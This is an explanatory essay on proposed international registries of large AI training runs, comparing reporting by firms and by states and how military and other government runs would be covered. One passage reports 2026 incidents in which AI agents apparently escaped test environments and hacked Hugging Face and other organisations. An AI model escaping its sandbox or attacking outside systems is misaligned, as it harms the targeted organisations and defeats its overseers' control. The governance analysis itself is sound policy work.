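# Government and military AI training runs in an international registry: reporting by firms and reporting by states

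## What a training-run registry records, and which government runs are in question

A training-run registry is a proposed international record of the largest computing jobs that produce artificial intelligence (AI) models. An international body would keep the record, in public or in confidence, and governments could use it to learn who is training a large model, where, and at what scale. Either the companies that train the models or the states where the training happens could report the runs. Who reports affects little besides paperwork for an ordinary commercial model, but it matters much more for models that governments build or commission, because a duty written for companies may not apply to an army.

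### Training runs and how to measure them

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes data. A training run is one continuous computing job, or a linked series of jobs, that produces a model or substantially changes one. Developers usually train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, images or other material. This stage has used most of the computing for most models so far. In post-training, developers train the model further with chosen examples or with rewards for good answers, to turn it into, for example, an assistant or a system for interpreting satellite images.

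The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic operations, that the computers perform. As a rule of thumb, the total for pre-training is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to run the model forward and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters.

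Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can realistically perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would need about 87 days.

Although the worry is about what a model can do, a registry would count operations, mostly because outsiders can check the count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, notes that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, whereas computing power is physical. The chips sit in large data centres, where an inspector can count them, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced ones. A developer can also estimate the number of operations (FLOP) from its plans before a run starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

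In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that the size of pre-training is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and they expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training or the everyday use of finished models. They also count better algorithms among the main difficulties, because a developer who needs fewer operations for the same result can stay under a fixed limit.

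That limit is the reporting threshold, the number of FLOP above which a run must be reported. No figure is settled. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* presents its thresholds as best guesses and suggests that such numbers might belong outside the treaty text, much as each country negotiates the details of nuclear inspections separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A registry alone requires only reporting, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a threshold above which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could halt development. The example here assumes a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the invented run uses three times that amount.

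### What an entry would contain

A useful entry would name the developer and give the run's place, size, dates and purpose, along with the safety tests the developer has done or plans to do. The entry for the invented run might list a named laboratory, two data centres in one country, 3×10^26 FLOP, training from March to May, a general-purpose language model, and tests before release of its hacking ability and its ability to help with biological weapons. Some of these items are much more sensitive than others when the developer works for a defence ministry, because the purpose of a run, or even its location, may be secret.

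The idea is older at the national level. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) appeared four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, when governments knew about such models only what companies chose to disclose. It proposed that each country register models somewhat above GPT-4's level, by size and capability. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. False or inadequate filings would bring substantial penalties, at the least removal from the registry, which would make it unlawful to deploy or use the model.

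This ban on use covered government customers as well as companies and individuals. The proposal had no separate rule for a government that trains its own model, perhaps because the obvious developers in 2023 were technology firms.

As of late November 2026, no binding worldwide registry of training runs exists. The closest recent step came that month in Paris, where several governments and AI companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security. Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports that the declaration is non-binding and includes plans for a public repository of non-sensitive information from risk assessments. The signatories also agreed to study a new mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The US Treasury secretary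 attended the meeting, but neither the United States nor China had signed when BetaKit published *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

China hosts a different venture, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists general aims, such as cooperation and safe development, and does not mention reporting training runs. By November the organization had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational, and China had been the first member to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international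 oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi also reached an understanding, but it concerns the use of AI in military operations, not its training (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Any legal duty developers have to notify someone comes from national or regional law.

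### Two ways to file

Under firm-based reporting, the developer files directly with the international body. It estimates from its plans how many FLOP the training run will take. If the total exceeds the threshold, the developer sends the registry an entry before training begins, then corrects the figures and adds test results afterwards. The developer is responsible for reporting and is fined if it breaks this duty. However, an international body has no courts or police of its own, so member states would probably have to write both the reporting duty and the fines into their domestic law.

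Under state-based reporting, companies report their training runs to a national authority, which submits a declaration to the international body covering the runs in its jurisdiction. The declaration also includes runs by public bodies if the agreement requires it. A declaration is a formal statement of activities or facilities made under an agreement, and others may check it. A company that hides a run from the authority faces a domestic penalty. If a government leaves a run out of its declaration, it has broken an international agreement, and other states have to respond through complaints, demands for inspection or sanctions.

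In the model outlined by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, developers notify either their host government or a designated international body before training, and the firms that rent out computing power confirm the notification before they grant access. This check doesn't cover developers that own their chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes domestic rules, which could include reports on data-centre use, and an international agency to harmonise and monitor them. This is closer to reporting by states.

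Other countries will want a way to check a filing, whether a firm or a state submits it. One way is compute accounting, which means checking that all use of known AI chips matches declared activity. The invented run takes about 208 million chip-hours. Suppose a data centre can account for all but 10 million of its chip-hours over the same three months. At the rate assumed earlier, those missing hours amount to about 1.4×10^25 FLOP, too little for a run above the threshold. Seven such centres working together would have just enough, and Scher and Thiergart expect this sort of problem to arise from advances in distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model.

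States can also agree on managed access, which is inspection under limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance. An inspector might count chips in a military data centre without seeing what is on the screens. States can use national technical means, their own intelligence tools such as satellites, to check one another without permission.

### Five kinds of government run

A government run is any training run that a state carries out, commissions or controls, for civil or military ends. Many rules that would otherwise apply to such runs contain a national-security exemption, which frees defence, intelligence or security activity from a duty. How much it exempts depends on its wording. An exclusive-purpose test exempts only what serves solely military or security purposes, so the rules would still cover a model used by both an air force and an airline. A self-judging exemption lets the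 state decide when the exemption applies, without outside review.

Two simple agreements, with no exemptions yet, show where the wording matters. The firm-based agreement requires any company to notify the registry before it trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. The state-based agreement requires each state to declare every run above that size in its jurisdiction. Each case considered here is a run of 3×10^26 FLOP, and only the developer differs. The cases are legal categories and don't show how many such runs governments have the chips for.

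Case A is a state laboratory, a research body that a government owns or mainly funds. It operates openly, announcing its work and publishing papers about it. Under the state-based agreement, the government includes the laboratory's training run in its national declaration like any other run. The firm-based agreement applies to companies, so a laboratory that is legally part of a ministry doesn't have to report. Changing "company" to "any person or public body" would require it to report, though fining the laboratory would largely move public money from one account to another.

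In case B the developer is a state-owned company, a separate legal person whose shares the government holds. The company files under one agreement and the state declares under the other, just as they would if the company were privately owned. Only a special exception for public enterprises would change that.

In Case C, a private contractor trains a model for a defence ministry on classified data. Because the contractor is a company, firm-based reporting appears to require it to report the run, but secrecy law may forbid it to tell an international body that the project exists. A national-security exemption would resolve the conflict by removing the duty to report. Without an exemption, the contractor has to break one of the rules or argue that the ministry is the real developer, since it ordered the work and perhaps owns the data centre. Under state-based reporting, the contractor does not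 have to report to the international body. The ministry's government has to send an entry unless an exemption covers the run, and it decides what to send.

In Case D, no company is involved: an armed force or an intelligence agency trains the model with its own staff on its own machines. A firm-based reporting duty would not apply unless it expressly mentioned such bodies. The state-based agreement, as drafted, does apply because it covers every run. If a self-judging exemption were added, the government that trained the model would also decide whether to report the run.

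Case E is a nationalised project, meaning AI development that a government has taken over or directs, with or without formal ownership. Scher and Thiergart imagine the major AI projects of the future as broadly of this type, with states heavily involved. If the original company still exists and does the training, the firm-based duty still formally binds it, even though officials now make the decisions. If the government has absorbed the staff and chips into a ministry or agency, the project is equivalent to case A or case D under a firm-based registry. The state-based duty still applies after the takeover, again subject to any exemption in the agreement.

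| Case | Firm-based reporting | State-based reporting |
|---|---|---|
| A. Openly run state laboratory | Depends on whether the duty covers public bodies as well as companies | Duty arises |
| B. State-owned company | Duty arises | Duty arises |
| C. Private contractor for a defence ministry, classified data | Duty arises on its face; depends on any national-security exemption and on who counts as the developer | Duty arises; depends on any national-security exemption |
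| D. Armed force or intelligence agency | No duty unless the wording names such bodies | Duty arises if the state must declare its own military runs; depends on any exemption |
| E. Nationalised project | Depends on whether a company remains the developer, and on any exemption | Duty arises; depends on any exemption |

The table assumes that the whole run takes place in one country, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions. If the contractor in case C does so, a firm-based duty can still apply to it, but a state-based agreement has to specify whether the contractor's home state or the state where the chips are declares the run, because otherwise each may leave it to the other.

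A ministry could also buy a commercial model that took 3×10^26 FLOP to train and is already in the registry, then use another 10^24 FLOP to post-train it on classified data. If the agreement counts both amounts, the military version is a run of 3.01×10^26 FLOP and needs its own entry. If it counts only the new training, the run is a hundredth of the threshold, and the registry lists only the commercial original.

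## The case for covering civilian developers only

Some governments might sign an agreement on commercial AI but refuse one that covered their armed forces. One answer is to leave military runs out, at least at first. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues for this in detail. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would check whether countries regulate their AI developers properly, but would have no say over AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The paper also supports rules for military AI, so it is mostly arguing that civilian AI should come first.

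### How the IAIO would work

The IAIO would certify states, whereas a licensing body would normally certify firms or individual projects. The IAIO would first write minimum standards with national regulators. Each state would put the standards into its own law and enforce them on the developers in its territory. The IAIO would then examine the state's laws and its capacity to enforce them, and certify the state if both were good enough. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

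Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If a country falls short of the agency's standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can prohibit that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The UN agency doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because the threat of losing a large market is usually enough to make countries comply.

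In the version of the standards Trager and colleagues sketch, a developer needs a licence for any frontier model (a general-purpose model capable enough to endanger public safety) that takes more than a set number of FLOP to train. Their example threshold is 10^24 FLOP, and the invented run of 3×10^26 is 300 times that. Before training starts, the developer tells its national regulator about the training procedure, data and hardware. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips also need a licence. They must refuse computing power to unlicensed developers and report any customer who trains a frontier model.

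This is close to state-based reporting, since firms deal with their own government and the government answers to the international body. But it isn't yet a registry, because a state has to show the IAIO its regulations to win its certificate but doesn't have to submit an entry for each run. Trager and colleagues chose this design partly because they fear that international staff could learn developers' technical secrets, or that someone could steal them from the IAIO's computers. National regulators would act as a firewall. To turn this plan into a registry, each regulator would also have to forward a few facts about every large run. The size, dates and place of a run reveal much less than the training method does, so regulators could probably share them and still protect developers' secrets.

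The proposal also shows that who files reports and whose runs they cover are separate choices. The simple state-based agreement considered earlier covers every training run in a country, including the military's. The IAIO is also state-based but excludes military runs. A country can therefore agree to reporting by states without agreeing to report its own military's runs.

### What counts as civilian

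Trager and colleagues count AI as civilian unless it is built under the state's "direct authority" and for a sensitive purpose, such as military or intelligence work. Only runs that meet both conditions fall outside the scheme.

The openly run state laboratory (case A) is under state authority, but it does ordinary research and publishes it, so its run counts as civilian. The IAIO's scope is therefore wider than a duty on companies alone, which could miss the laboratory. The state-owned company's run (case B) also counts as civilian, as long as the company is training a commercial model. The run by an armed force or intelligence agency (case D) is excluded, as intended.

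The private contractor that trains a model for a defence ministry (case C) is harder to classify. The model's purpose is plainly sensitive, but it is unclear whether a company under contract works under the state's "direct authority". If the phrase means the government's own staff and chain of command, the run is civilian and the scheme covers it. If a detailed contract is enough to establish direct authority, the run is exempt.

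Two other descriptions of the same proposal differ on whether it would cover the contractor's training run. The introduction to the 2023 report bases the exemption on the context in which people apply the technology, which would exempt the run because a defence ministry will use the model. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes. Read literally, that exclusion would not apply to the run, since a company built the model. Drafters of a real agreement would have to choose between these tests, and the choice would matter a great deal to defence contractors.

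A registry would also struggle to separate civilian from military models by application, because the same commercial model can be used in an office or a command post, and a developer who files before training can't know who all its later customers will be. The registry would more or less have to go by who builds the model and why.

In the nationalised project (case E), state authority is clear once officials direct the work, but the purpose may be mixed, since one general model could serve tax offices, hospitals and an intelligence agency. The definition has no rule for mixed purposes. If a single sensitive purpose were enough for an exemption, a government could exempt its national project by adding the defence ministry to the list of users.

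### The arguments for starting there, and later events

Trager and colleagues begin by noting that companies lead the field. Industry produced the overwhelming majority of cutting-edge models in 2022, and the report cites estimates that US firms invested about $47 billion in AI that year, against about $3 billion from the US government. If nearly all large runs are commercial, a civilian registry misses little. But this argument depends heavily on companies keeping their lead, and the report says only that they lead "at least for now". Spending is also a rough guide to what a registry would miss, because a government with a small share of total investment could still carry out one very large run, and that might be the run other countries most want to know about. Data on who owns the computing power would test the argument better.

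They also expect the serious risks to appear first in civilian AI. The 2026 accidents at three private companies fit this quite well. In July, OpenAI said that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

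But the public knows about these accidents largely because companies disclosed them. An intelligence agency would probably classify a similar accident, so we can't tell from the public record whether military projects have had any. Trager and colleagues also give reasons to think that military AI could be more dangerous in the long run. Armed forces control most of the world's most destructive weapons, and competition between them can be fiercer than between firms. States that have fallen behind may have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety. Their claim about which risks come first could still be true, but these points make it a poor reason to leave military runs out permanently.

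Another argument is speed. Trager and colleagues don't want the regulation of companies to wait for arms control, which is slow and often fails. Events have largely supported their pessimism about arms control. In February 2026, 85 countries attended the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 signed its declaration, as The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports, and neither the United States nor China did.

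The declaration was not binding. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and robust testing. Signatories also promised to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which in practice lets each state decide what to share. The principles that The Straits Times describes concern how armed forces use AI and who is responsible for it, and none of them provides for recording training runs.

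Around 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a more modest text at the earlier summits, so support fell as the commitments became more concrete. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Governments might all be safer if they accepted limits, but each fears being the only one to do so. A registry of military runs would face the same difficulty, because a state that declared its runs honestly would inform rivals who might declare nothing.

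The United Nations is at an even earlier stage. On 22 October 2026 its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, launched a forum on military AI, which WAM's *UN to launch forum on AI in international peace and security* (2026) describes as the first in the UN system. The forum will work on voluntary guidelines for companies that design military AI, on the misuse of AI by armed groups, and on a shared vocabulary, because states mean different things by words such as "autonomy" and "safety". UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). Governments, companies, academics and civil-society groups can take part. UNIDIR does not describe the forum as having any power to regulate or to collect declarations.

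Countries that still need a common vocabulary are probably years away from declaring military training runs to one another. But the five official nuclear powers, including the United States and China, all help fund the institute, according to Geiss in Berliner Zeitung's *KI im Krieg*. They are at least willing to pay for a place to discuss the subject.

The optimism about a civilian regime has proved less justified. Trager and colleagues recommended that states agree on its structure within six months of a global summit. Britain was then planning such a summit for late 2023, but three years later the IAIO does not exist.

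The call for control of frontier AI that Norway and Finland launched in September 2026 is a useful comparison with REAIM. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The text never mentions the military, defence or weapons, and it has no military exemption. It requires all AI to comply with international law, but the testing duty falls only on companies.

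It is unclear whether the international body proposed by Norway and Finland would deal with armed forces. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA. Trager and colleagues use "IAEA for AI" to mean something that would apply to both civilian and military uses, and they expected it to take much longer than their own scheme.

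The version of 21 September lists names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those missing. Britain and France, two important military powers, had signed the military declaration in February. So a text with no specific requests of armed forces attracted fewer countries than one written about them.

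These numbers are limited evidence. The September call was only a day or two old and still open for signature, and it went further than the REAIM principles by asking for mandatory testing and a possible new institution. Britain's prime minister also said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that countries will agree quickly once military AI is excluded. Trump and Xi, whose governments signed neither text, did reach an understanding on AI in military operations. A narrow bilateral deal on a military subject may sometimes be easier to reach than a broad civilian one. The argument that a civilian-only approach is faster is stronger for domestic rules, because governments can regulate companies without waiting for other countries.

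Trager and colleagues argue that civilian rules can influence military AI indirectly. Armed forces rely on civilian technology and supply chains, so safer commercial models should make some military systems safer. People may also come to expect military AI to be as reliable as civilian standards require. Regulators would gain practice with monitoring methods they could later adapt for military sites, such as checking that a run took place on the hardware the developer named. Records of who owns AI chips, which the IAIO could keep, might also help with military rules.

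How well this works depends on how a military gets its model. In the earlier example, a ministry buys a registered commercial model and post-trains it on classified data. A civilian registry would already record over 99% of the computing that went into the military version, and any safety tests the developer reported. It would contain nothing about the classified post-training, which could be what makes the model good at choosing targets. If an intelligence agency trains its own model from scratch, there is no civilian entry and the influence is much weaker. Monitoring methods would carry over in either case, although a defence ministry will resist inspection more than a company that needs a licence to sell its product.

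### Whether risky work would move behind the exemption

The main objection to a civilian-only agreement is that it could move the riskiest work into military programmes. Suppose a country requires a licence and outside tests for a training run, and the tests would delay it by several months. The developer and its government could avoid the delay by putting the project under the defence ministry, and could keep the same staff, chips and model. Stricter civilian rules would make this more tempting, and so would foreign interest in the project.

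An exemption for military runs also makes civilian runs harder to check. If inspectors found enough unexplained chip-hours in a country's data centres for a training run, the government could reply that the work was military, and under a civilian-only agreement the inspectors would have no right to ask further questions. A government could give the same answer about a commercial run it had failed to declare, so the exemption would protect some commercial runs too.

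Commercial interest limits the problem to some extent, because most companies want to sell their models and the licences that Trager and colleagues describe cover deployment as well as development. A company that trained a model under military authority would still need a licence before offering it to the public. The exemption is therefore most attractive for government-funded projects that need no other customers. But a licence at the point of sale comes too late for a registry meant to receive reports of runs before they start.

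Trade sanctions have a similar gap. A ban on importing a country's AI products hurts its exporters, but not an army that keeps its model to itself. A ban on chip exports to the country would affect the army, since a military data centre needs chips as much as a commercial one does. But the IAIO could trigger that ban only by finding fault with the country's civilian regulation, because it has no standards for regulating military AI.

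Supporters of a civilian-only agreement can reply that an agreement without the major powers covers almost nothing. If demanding military declarations keeps the United States and China out, the registry loses their commercial runs as well as their military ones. Civilian entries from both countries would be much more useful than a complete set of entries from countries that train few large models. The REAIM result makes this a serious argument. Trager and colleagues also say that governments should pursue military regulation in parallel, so they don't propose leaving military training unregulated permanently.

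The September call placed no duty on armed forces, yet neither the United States nor China signed it, which casts doubt on the reply's assumption that military coverage is what keeps the major powers away. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that in the same week President Trump came out strongly against AI safety measures and vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. He was objecting to the regulation of companies, which a military exemption does not address. Leaving the military out may be necessary to bring the United States and China in, but it was not enough in September.

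Trager and colleagues suggest that a few major countries could start the scheme and use trade to draw in the rest. The September signatories include several large economies and might try this without the United States or China, but their registry would probably miss most of the largest runs while those two stayed out. As far as the public record shows, nobody has yet offered either country a binding civilian-only registry, so how much they would value the exemption is still a guess.

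## The case for states declaring every large run, including their own

A civilian-only registry omits models that armed forces train themselves, and a government can remove other projects from it by bringing them under state authority. The alternative is for each state to declare every large run in its jurisdiction, including its own. The main argument for this is that treaties bind states, and a company has to report only because some state has put the duty into its law. A duty placed only on firms therefore binds nobody when an armed force or intelligence agency does the training (case D), and possibly nobody in a nationalised project (case E).

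Even if a firm-based agreement also required "any public body" to report, an intelligence agency would do so only if its government told it to, so other countries would still be relying on the government's promise.

### What a government would have to file

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is the fullest text that takes this view. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The drafters offer the text as an illustration and write that they are not policymakers or experts in international law. A new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would run the treaty.

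Under Article IV, anyone may carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the ISIA. A state must report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before they start, and larger runs are illegal. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about 18 days for a run of 10^22 FLOP, and 1,000 would need about 29 days for 10^24. The hypothetical run of 3×10^26 FLOP is 300 times the limit, so no developer could lawfully do it. Governments that don't want a ban could still adopt the reporting rule with higher thresholds.

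That rule applies to runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", where a Party is a state that has joined. "The Party" covers armies and intelligence agencies, and "any entity within its jurisdiction" covers companies. In case C, it no longer matters whether the contractor or the ministry counts as the developer, because the same state reports either way.

The wording leaves a gap for runs done abroad, because "conducted" is narrower than "commissioned". If a ministry pays a foreign company to train a model on foreign chips, the company's state has to report the run, but the ministry's state can argue that it doesn't have to. If the company's state has not joined the treaty, the run may go unreported.

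The draft deals more neatly with a ministry that buys a commercial model and post-trains it on classified data. It sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, so nobody has to decide whether to add that compute to the compute used to train the original model. The post-training run in the earlier example used 10^24 FLOP, so it would be illegal.

Suppose an air force plans a run of 5×10^23 FLOP to build a model that interprets satellite images. Before training starts, the country's government sends the ISIA all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. It also gives ISIA staff supervised access to all the training data, with safeguards against copying and a log of who looked at what. The ISIA can ask for more documents, and it can refuse the run if its staff can't see enough of the data. It also approves in advance small changes that the air force may make during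 training.

The ISIA then has 30 days to respond, and silence counts as approval. It can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice, although the government can appeal against an excessive delay. During training, the ISIA may monitor the run and ask for the final model and for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can order a pause. This process is much closer to a licence than to the short registry entry described earlier.

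The ISIA keeps all this from other members unless it decides that a run breaks the treaty, in which case it gives them enough information to judge for themselves. Article XIII contains another exception that would matter to a defence ministry. The ISIA's head, the Director-General, may release detailed information to member states or the public if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

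### How the draft treats secret sites

None of the draft's 15 articles exempts the military. The ISIA's Executive Council can grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote, and the examples in the text are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A government could ask for an exception for a military project, but it would need ten of the 15 votes. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each have a seat but no veto, and their five votes alone couldn't approve an exception.

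Under Article VII, states accept continuous checks at every site with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, and the ISIA adapts its methods to how sensitive each site is for national security. These can include cameras, power measurements, and re-running samples of the declared work at an ISIA facility. Re-running a military job would expose its code and data, while measuring its power use would reveal much less, so inspectors at an air base would presumably start with power measurements. The drafters say in a note that checks should be narrow where possible, to protect military secrets held on the chips.

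If no available method gives the ISIA enough assurance, the chips must be switched off. The rule has no military exception, so a state that keeps inspectors out of a data centre to protect secrets loses the use of it.

Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If a majority of the Executive Council agrees, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. The host has a say in choosing the inspectors, who may share only information relevant to the treaty.

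To enforce the treaty, members may, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a state that is trying to build superintelligence. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. It is hard to imagine a major military power signing this at present, and the treaty is meant for a world whose governments have already accepted that superintelligence is a mortal danger. The reporting rule doesn't depend on the ban or the air strikes, but it does require some way to check what governments report about themselves.

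### How a government would collect its own filings

A state has to find out about its runs before it can declare them. For commercial runs, Belfield describes a system in which companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, and might later have to submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe. They would also report on their security, large data centres and test results. Countries could not import the most advanced chips unless the proposed international agency had certified their system.

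These domestic duties fall on companies, so they wouldn't require a ministry to notify anyone. That gap matters because Belfield's last proposal suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier runs themselves, in a joint project with companies. A government would then be supervising a developer in which it was also a partner.

Article IX of the draft treaty is only a partial model for the missing institution. It requires each state to create or empower a domestic agency to enforce limits on AI research. The agency keeps in touch with researchers, sets penalties, and runs a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. But it doesn't collect reports of training runs, and the article gives it no explicit power over ministries.

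An authority that collected reports from the whole state would need the power to require them. It would probably have to answer to the head of government, because a defence ministry can ignore an office of equal rank. Some of its staff would need security clearances to read about secret projects. Each ministry, armed service and intelligence agency could name an official to sign a return every three months, even when there is nothing to report, because a signed false statement is easier to punish than silence. The authority could then compare the returns with chip purchases, electricity contracts and bills for rented computing, so that it would not rely on agencies to disclose their secret projects.

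Having states declare every large run would also help the contractor in case C. The contractor would report to the ministry's signing official, who is already allowed to know about the project, and so would never have to choose between complying with the registry and obeying the secrecy law.

Central collection also lets a state add up contributions from different agencies. Suppose an army and an intelligence agency each contribute 6×10^25 FLOP to the same model. Each contribution is below the 10^26 threshold, but the whole run is 1.2×10^26 FLOP. Only an office that can see both contributions would know that the state has a run to declare.

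The government would then have to decide whether to send abroad a full declaration, a summary, or only a statement that a run exists. The table applies these three levels of detail to the invented run in case D.

| Level | What the state sends for case D | What other states can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Name of the agency, both data centres, 3×10^26 FLOP, March to May, purpose, safety tests | Compare the run with chip use at each site and ask about the tests |
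| Summary | "A state body", 2–4×10^26 FLOP, first half of the year, whether it did safety tests | Compare the run roughly with the country's total chip use |
| Existence-only | One state run above 10^26 FLOP this year | Count runs |

Even the full version is far milder than Article IV, since it includes no code, data or checkpoints.

The wider the range a state may declare in a summary, the more computing it can hide. The invented run takes about 208 million chip-hours. If the government may declare it as "between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP", the entry could account for up to 694 million chip-hours, enough to hide two more runs of the same size. With a range of 2–4×10^26 FLOP, the hidden surplus is at most 10^26 FLOP, which is just at the threshold. An existence-only declaration has no upper limit, so it is useless for compute accounting unless the state also declares the total chip-hours its armed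 forces have used.

A government could combine the levels. The national authority would keep the full file under seal and send a summary abroad. In a dispute, inspectors could see parts of the file under managed access.

### Self-reporting, secrecy and hidden projects

The obvious weakness of state declarations is that the state reports on itself. The air force's filing passes through the government that ordered the run, and no outside company can refuse to sign it. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to defeat the checks, so they propose backing self-reports with physical inspection. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. The two authors also expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to work well, and note that both have strong precedents.

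Scher and Thiergart estimate that most of the verification methods they examine need years of research, and re-running a sample of declared work requires a data centre that both sides trust. They argue that inspectors with enough physical access can often do without the missing technology. However, a defence ministry is more likely to refuse physical access than any other demand.

Still, in case D nobody outside the state can report the run, so without a self-report there is usually no report. A false declaration at least gives other countries a specific claim to test against their own intelligence. It also breaks the agreement, whereas the same secret run would not violate a civilian-only agreement. This reply is good for runs in data centres that other countries already know about, but weaker for hidden sites, where it depends on how well others can find undeclared chips. The best evidence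 of how often governments lie is the record of past weapons declarations.

Secrecy is a different kind of objection because it applies to honest states too. Under Article IV, the air force's code would reveal its training methods, and its data could reveal how sharp its satellite images are or which places it watches. A checkpoint is a copy of the military model. A defence ministry would have to trust the ISIA's computers and every staff member who handled this material. The treaty also permits attacks, and the locations of important data centres would be useful to an attacker.

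A registry needs very little of this material. From the size and date of a run, a rival can learn how much computing a state used, but not whether the model is meant for planning air raids or processing invoices. But size alone is a rough measure of strength. A government that has never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP may not want its rivals to know, and they would learn it even from an existence-only declaration, because the government would have to report zero runs. A state well ahead of its rivals has less to fear from such a declaration, which would not show how far ahead it was. Declarations might also calm a rival that had assumed the worst, but only if the rival believed them.

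The hardest cases are compartmented projects, which are known only to a short list of people. Most officials with security clearances are not on the list, and the national authority's staff may not be either. The government may also have a policy of never confirming that such a project exists, in which case even an existence-only declaration would reveal too much.

Governments can deal with some of this through procedure. They could require the list for every project above the threshold to include one senior person from the authority. They could also declare one yearly total for all state bodies, so that an entry of "four runs" would not show which agency carried them out. A combined total would hide little in a country where only one agency can do such work.

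Whether a government's leaders could be unaware of one of its own training runs depends heavily on the reporting threshold. They could easily overlook 16 chips running for 18 days at an intelligence agency, which is enough to reach the draft treaty's reporting limit. At 10^26 FLOP, they are unlikely to be unaware, because 100,000 chips and the electricity for three months of training are hard to miss. The problem at that scale is mostly that a government may refuse to admit the project exists.

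Article IV requires a state that belatedly discovers a run above the legal limit to report and stop it. The run can resume only with the ISIA's approval. This gives an honest government a way to correct its record. However, the article doesn't promise lenient treatment, and the state loses the project at least for a time, so ministers may prefer not to look closely for such runs. A registry without a ban could avoid this problem by accepting late entries without penalty for a fixed period.

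The draft also relies on insiders to report violations. It protects public officials and contractors who report to the ISIA, including from prosecution, cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting, and obliges member states to offer them asylum. A state that joined would therefore be allowing its own intelligence officers to report secret projects to an international body. Insiders may well be the best source of information about a compartmented project, but I expect governments that prosecute leaks to strike out this article before almost any other.

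### A confidential exchange between two states

Two rivals, such as the United States and China, could try a smaller arrangement in which each tells the other in confidence about runs above an agreed threshold, including government runs. No international staff would see the lists, and either side could stop if it thought the other was cheating. Scher and Thiergart say their work can be read as an answer to how these two governments would check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They also note that cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through chip export controls and very strong security, because Washington could then control frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. Under that approach, other countries would still learn nothing about the US government's own runs.

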